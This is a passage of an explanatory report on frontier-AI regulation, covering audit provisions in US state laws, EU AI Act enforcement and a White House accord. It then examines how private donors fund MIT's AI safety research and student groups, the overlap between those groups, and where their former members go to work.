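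The audits are weaker than they sound. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company that promised very little could pass easily, while one that missed one of its own strict limits might fail. The public auditing standards that Huttenlocher and colleagues wanted would make such results less likely. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

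Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) traces the Illinois law's definitions, thresholds and structure to the California and New York laws, so these similarities to the MIT proposals aren't evidence of MIT's influence.

Two California bills from 2025 cover other parts of the MIT framework. SB 813 proposed that private bodies chosen by the state certify AI developers, which is closer to Hadfield and Clark's private regulators than to a single body like FINRA. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state. Registration would make auditors easier to identify, but it wouldn't specify what they should test.

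The EU has stronger powers over general models. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can evaluate a model, order its provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026. The Institute for Law & AI points out that developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, but the act defines a serious incident only for AI systems and not for the models inside them.

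On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which looks a little like self-regulation under federal oversight. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary, whereas FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry.

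Only Congress could turn the accord into something closer to what Huttenlocher and colleagues described. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim thought GAAIA, a federal AI bill, was unlikely to pass because House Democrats planned to oppose it strongly and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

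## Students, funders and company ties

Private donors have paid for a good deal of the work at MIT on the dangers of advanced AI, including professors' research and the student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). Some former MAIA members now work at AI companies, at non-profits that test those companies' models, or in government.

### How the student group grew

At the start of autumn 2022, about 15 Harvard and MIT students were meeting weekly to read alignment papers. Three months later there were two large organisations, MAIA and the Harvard AI Safety Team. The organisers described what had worked and what hadn't in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*.

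The organisers advertised in advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked members to message their friends. They presented alignment mainly as a set of interesting technical problems and put less emphasis on its moral importance. More than 230 people applied for the introductory course and about 130 enrolled. Participants did the reading during two-hour meetings, with food, and the organisers found that this led to much better discussions than reading at home. Nearly all the discussion leaders had done research on the subject.

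Only about 60 of the 130 were still attending when the organisers wrote their review, and MIT had lost a larger share than Harvard. The organisers weren't sure why. MAIA had started later in the term and had no office, so it met in classrooms all over the university. Fewer people had joined with friends, and MIT students may have disliked reading groups. The course also left its most popular material, on interpretability, until the seventh and eighth weeks, when many people had dropped out.

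The organisers put so much effort into beginners that they neglected students who already knew the subject. A programme that paired 20 students with research mentors didn't start until late October, so most of the students did little research that term. In the discussion below the review, one organiser guessed that the projects were mostly useful for learning skills, and had warned students that some projects probably wouldn't help with alignment.

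To address the most concrete of these problems, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $143,751 to rent an office for MAIA. In December 2023 it recommended another $612,470 for the office and running costs, as recorded in Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — General Support for MIT AI Alignment*.

Both grants went to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin and colleagues (2022), who had helped run the student groups, set it up to help Boston-area students start careers in AI safety. It is now the parent organisation of MAIA and the Harvard group, which has become the AI Safety Student Team.

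The two groups hold a weekend workshop together every semester, and the Harvard group runs an eight-week course on AI policy. MAIA and CBAI run a bootcamp outside term time. It requires only Python and basic linear algebra, and aims to teach students to reproduce published machine learning papers.

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) now teaches its own introductory course in sections of about ten people, with two discussion leaders and dinner. Anyone can apply, but MIT students get preference. More than 1,300 people have joined MAIA's Slack workspace, about four times the number of active members. The group's total of 43 papers includes work by alumni, so it doesn't show how much research students do while they are members.

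MAIA's main website describes its members as students working to reduce risks from advanced AI. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* describes the group more narrowly, as a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI". A student worried about chatbots and loneliness would fit only the first description.

### Where the money comes from

The largest donors behind the published grants are Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy advises their foundation, Good Ventures, on what to support. Since 2014, Open Philanthropy has allocated more than $4 billion to causes including global health, biosecurity and AI safety, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

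The table lists published private grants for work on AI risk and AI progress at MIT.

| Recipient | Funder or adviser | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureTech (Neil Thompson) | Open Philanthropy | $550,688 | November 2020, increased by October 2021 |
| FutureTech | Open Philanthropy | $13,277,348 | March 2022, for four years |
| FutureTech | Open Philanthropy | $2,911,324 | July 2023, for four years |
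| FutureTech | Open Philanthropy | $3,600,000 | 2025 |
| Aleksander Madry's lab | Open Philanthropy | $1,430,000 | Date not stated, for three years |
| MAIA's office, through CBAI | Open Philanthropy | $143,751 | Date not stated |
| MAIA's office and running costs, through CBAI | Open Philanthropy | $612,470 | December 2023 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | AI2050 | Not stated | 2022 |

FutureTech received $20.3 million of the $22.5 million in the table, or about 90%. Its first grant was $275,344, according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research*, and Open Philanthropy later doubled it. The 2022 grant, worth about $3.3 million a year, let Thompson turn his research into an organisation with its own staff. MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project* says the new group's purpose is to analyse how progress in computing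 creates economic growth.

Open Philanthropy supported Madry's work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". The grant was probably made between late 2020 and early 2022, judging by its place in Open Philanthropy's list of grants to MIT. Open Philanthropy also recommended a grant of $330,792 to Stanford for robustness research by Dimitris Tsipras, who co-wrote Madry's 2017 paper on adversarial training.

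Hadfield-Menell's fellowship came from AI2050, a programme backed by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. Hadfield-Menell's project falls under alignment, the third on the programme's list of hard problems. He proposed to build AI systems that can manage uncertainty about their rewards, and to vary the range of rewards they consider according to how much influence they have on the world. Until his promotion, he also held a junior professorship named after two other donors, Bonnie and Marty Tenenbaum.

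The table leaves out federal research grants, which pay for much of the science at American universities, and member organisations' contributions to Media Lab programmes. It also leaves out the financier Stephen Schwarzman's gift, which helped MIT create the college of computing named after him. It therefore shows who paid for particular projects, but not how much any group depends on one donor.

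The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, campaigns and funds researchers. Its donors have included Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and its AI safety fellowships are named after Buterin. One went to Usman Anwar, a doctoral student at Cambridge and a co-author of the 2023 survey of RLHF's problems. He also had an Open Philanthropy fellowship, according to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*.

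### People who belong to several groups

MIT's groups have different theories of what AI might do wrong, but many people have worked in more than one of them. The table matches the student groups' organisers and speakers with the Algorithmic Alignment Group's publications, the *Team* pages of the MIT AI Risk Repository and MIT FutureTech, and work from Tegmark's group.

| Person | Role in the student groups | Research at or with MIT |
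|---|---|---|
| Eric Michaud | Organised MAIA's reading group on deep learning | Work with Tegmark on scaling and narrow AI; 2023 RLHF survey |
| Sam Marks | Organised the 2022 introductory course | Work with Tegmark on true and false statements; 2023 RLHF survey |
| Xander Davies | Helped run the groups and co-founded CBAI | 2023 RLHF survey |
| Oam Patel | Organised the student research programme | Work with Stephen Casper and Hadfield-Menell on adversarial training |
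| Tamay Besiroglu | Ran forecasting workshops | Formerly at FutureTech; 2024 study of algorithmic progress |
| David Turturean | MAIA organiser | Undergraduate research on the AI Risk Repository |

Tegmark is MAIA's faculty adviser. Casper, Hadfield-Menell's doctoral student, has also helped with the AI Risk Repository, as have Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and three people from CBAI.

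This overlap makes agreement between the groups weaker evidence. If the Repository team and Casper's group both consider a danger neglected, they may not have reached that view independently. But people can work together without agreeing on much. Tegmark and Hadfield-Menell, for instance, co-authored the paper on inside access for auditors.

Hadfield-Menell's profile on the Future of Life Institute's website is another example. Asked why he cares about "AI existential safety", he gives a long-standing concern of his, that AI systems tend to give people what they can measure, which pushes resources towards simple goals. He says he wants technology to support a rich variety of values. He accepts the institute's term but doesn't mention extinction.

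### Where the students go

Former MAIA members have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research. Others have joined the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* lists these employers but not how many people went to each, so it doesn't show whether most went to companies.

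Some of Madry's students have, like him, gone from MIT to OpenAI, and at least one of his recent doctoral graduates is a researcher there. A few people move in the other direction, including Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start RESI.

An evaluator who was at university with a company's engineers may understand their systems better and get franker answers, but may also find it harder to publish something that damages a friend's employer. METR's detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in suggests that such connections haven't made it soft on OpenAI. Connections may matter more in small decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as which problems to leave out of a report.

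Advisory work is harder to trace than grants or jobs. Hadfield-Menell's MIT home page mentions no role at any company, so it doesn't confirm that he advises the chatbot company Character.AI. But a home page isn't a declaration of interests, and any professor may have outside work that theirs doesn't mention. A public register of advisory roles would be much better evidence.

### Whether donors narrow the questions

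Donors can have a large effect on research just by deciding which researchers can afford to hire, even if they don't dictate results. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to MIT contains two recipients for AI research, Thompson and Madry, both under "potential risks from advanced AI". The list has no grants for the Media Lab's studies of loneliness. Students may learn which subjects lead to offices, fellowships and jobs. If many of those jobs are at AI companies, students may also become reluctant to ask whether the companies should be building these systems at all.

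The argument for private money is that it pays for things academics otherwise struggle to get. A four-year grant covers salaries for long enough to build a research team. MAIA can offer its members an office and free computing power, and a company can give researchers data that nobody else has. Private donors also offer some protection from changes in government policy. For example, the US government dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, while FutureTech's 2022 grant was for four years regardless of federal policy.

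FutureTech is the best test of these arguments because it has received most of the money. Its first grant funded research on how better algorithms affect economic growth, how much computing machine learning uses, and what deep learning costs. The group has since published on all three. In 2022 its stated purpose was still to study computing and growth, but in 2024 it released the AI Risk Repository. This moved the group closer to its donors' main interest, although the grant records don't show whether the donors asked for it.

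The donors' money may have affected which subjects FutureTech chose, but there is little sign that it affected the results. The group has not consistently produced alarming answers, even if its donors wanted them. Its work on algorithms makes a sudden intelligence explosion look less likely, and Daron Acemoglu used its study of computer vision in his low estimate of AI's economic effects. Most of the Repository concerns harms other than loss of control.

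Madry and Hadfield-Menell were each already studying a question their funder liked when it chose them. Madry published his adversarial training method in 2017, roughly three or more years before his grant. Hadfield-Menell had been writing about machines that are uncertain of their rewards since 2016, six years before his fellowship. This supports the critics only in part, since the funders didn't change what these researchers studied but did help them do more of it.

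The evidence that money narrows the discussion is stronger for students. A Carnegie Mellon student who blogs as edwardf8 (2026) described a workshop that MAIA and the Harvard group held in March 2026. In one session, an Anthropic employee asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than a billion people under various kinds of regulation. The next day's speakers came from companies, non-profits and groups that recruit people into AI safety, and David Bau was the only academic.

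The student had arrived at the workshop "very anti-company" but wrote after the first day that "maybe working at OpenAI isn't inherently wrong". Many people there expected AI to automate research within a few years and thought the leading companies were the best place to work on the problem. The student met some resistance to the idea of an academic career, and thought the discussion focused too much on superintelligence and too little on other dangers.

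But the student still planned to go to graduate school and favoured strict regulation afterwards, so the workshop didn't simply turn a sceptic into a recruit. This is also one person's account of one weekend. MAIA's recent guests have included Josh Clymer of OpenAI and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence. These speakers disagree sharply about what to do but mostly agree about which danger matters, which is the kind of narrowness the critics would expect.

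The Media Lab's partnership with OpenAI made it possible to run checks on millions of ChatGPT conversations, which no outside researcher could have done, and the two teams published some unwelcome findings about heavy users. However, their trial had no group without a chatbot. There is no evidence that OpenAI objected to such a group, but a research team with no company partner would have found it easier to include one, because it wouldn't have needed a chatbot maker's agreement to test whether people are better off without chatbots.

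On this evidence, access and money have helped MIT's researchers answer questions they already had. The more plausible harm is that other questions went unstudied because nobody funded them, which a list of grants can't show. Coefficient Giving could make this easier to judge by publishing short, anonymous descriptions of the proposals it rejects. If it rejected many good proposals on subjects such as loneliness or workplace surveillance, the critics would have a much stronger case. If researchers rarely proposed such work, the gap would more likely come from what they choose to study or what they expect a donor to want.
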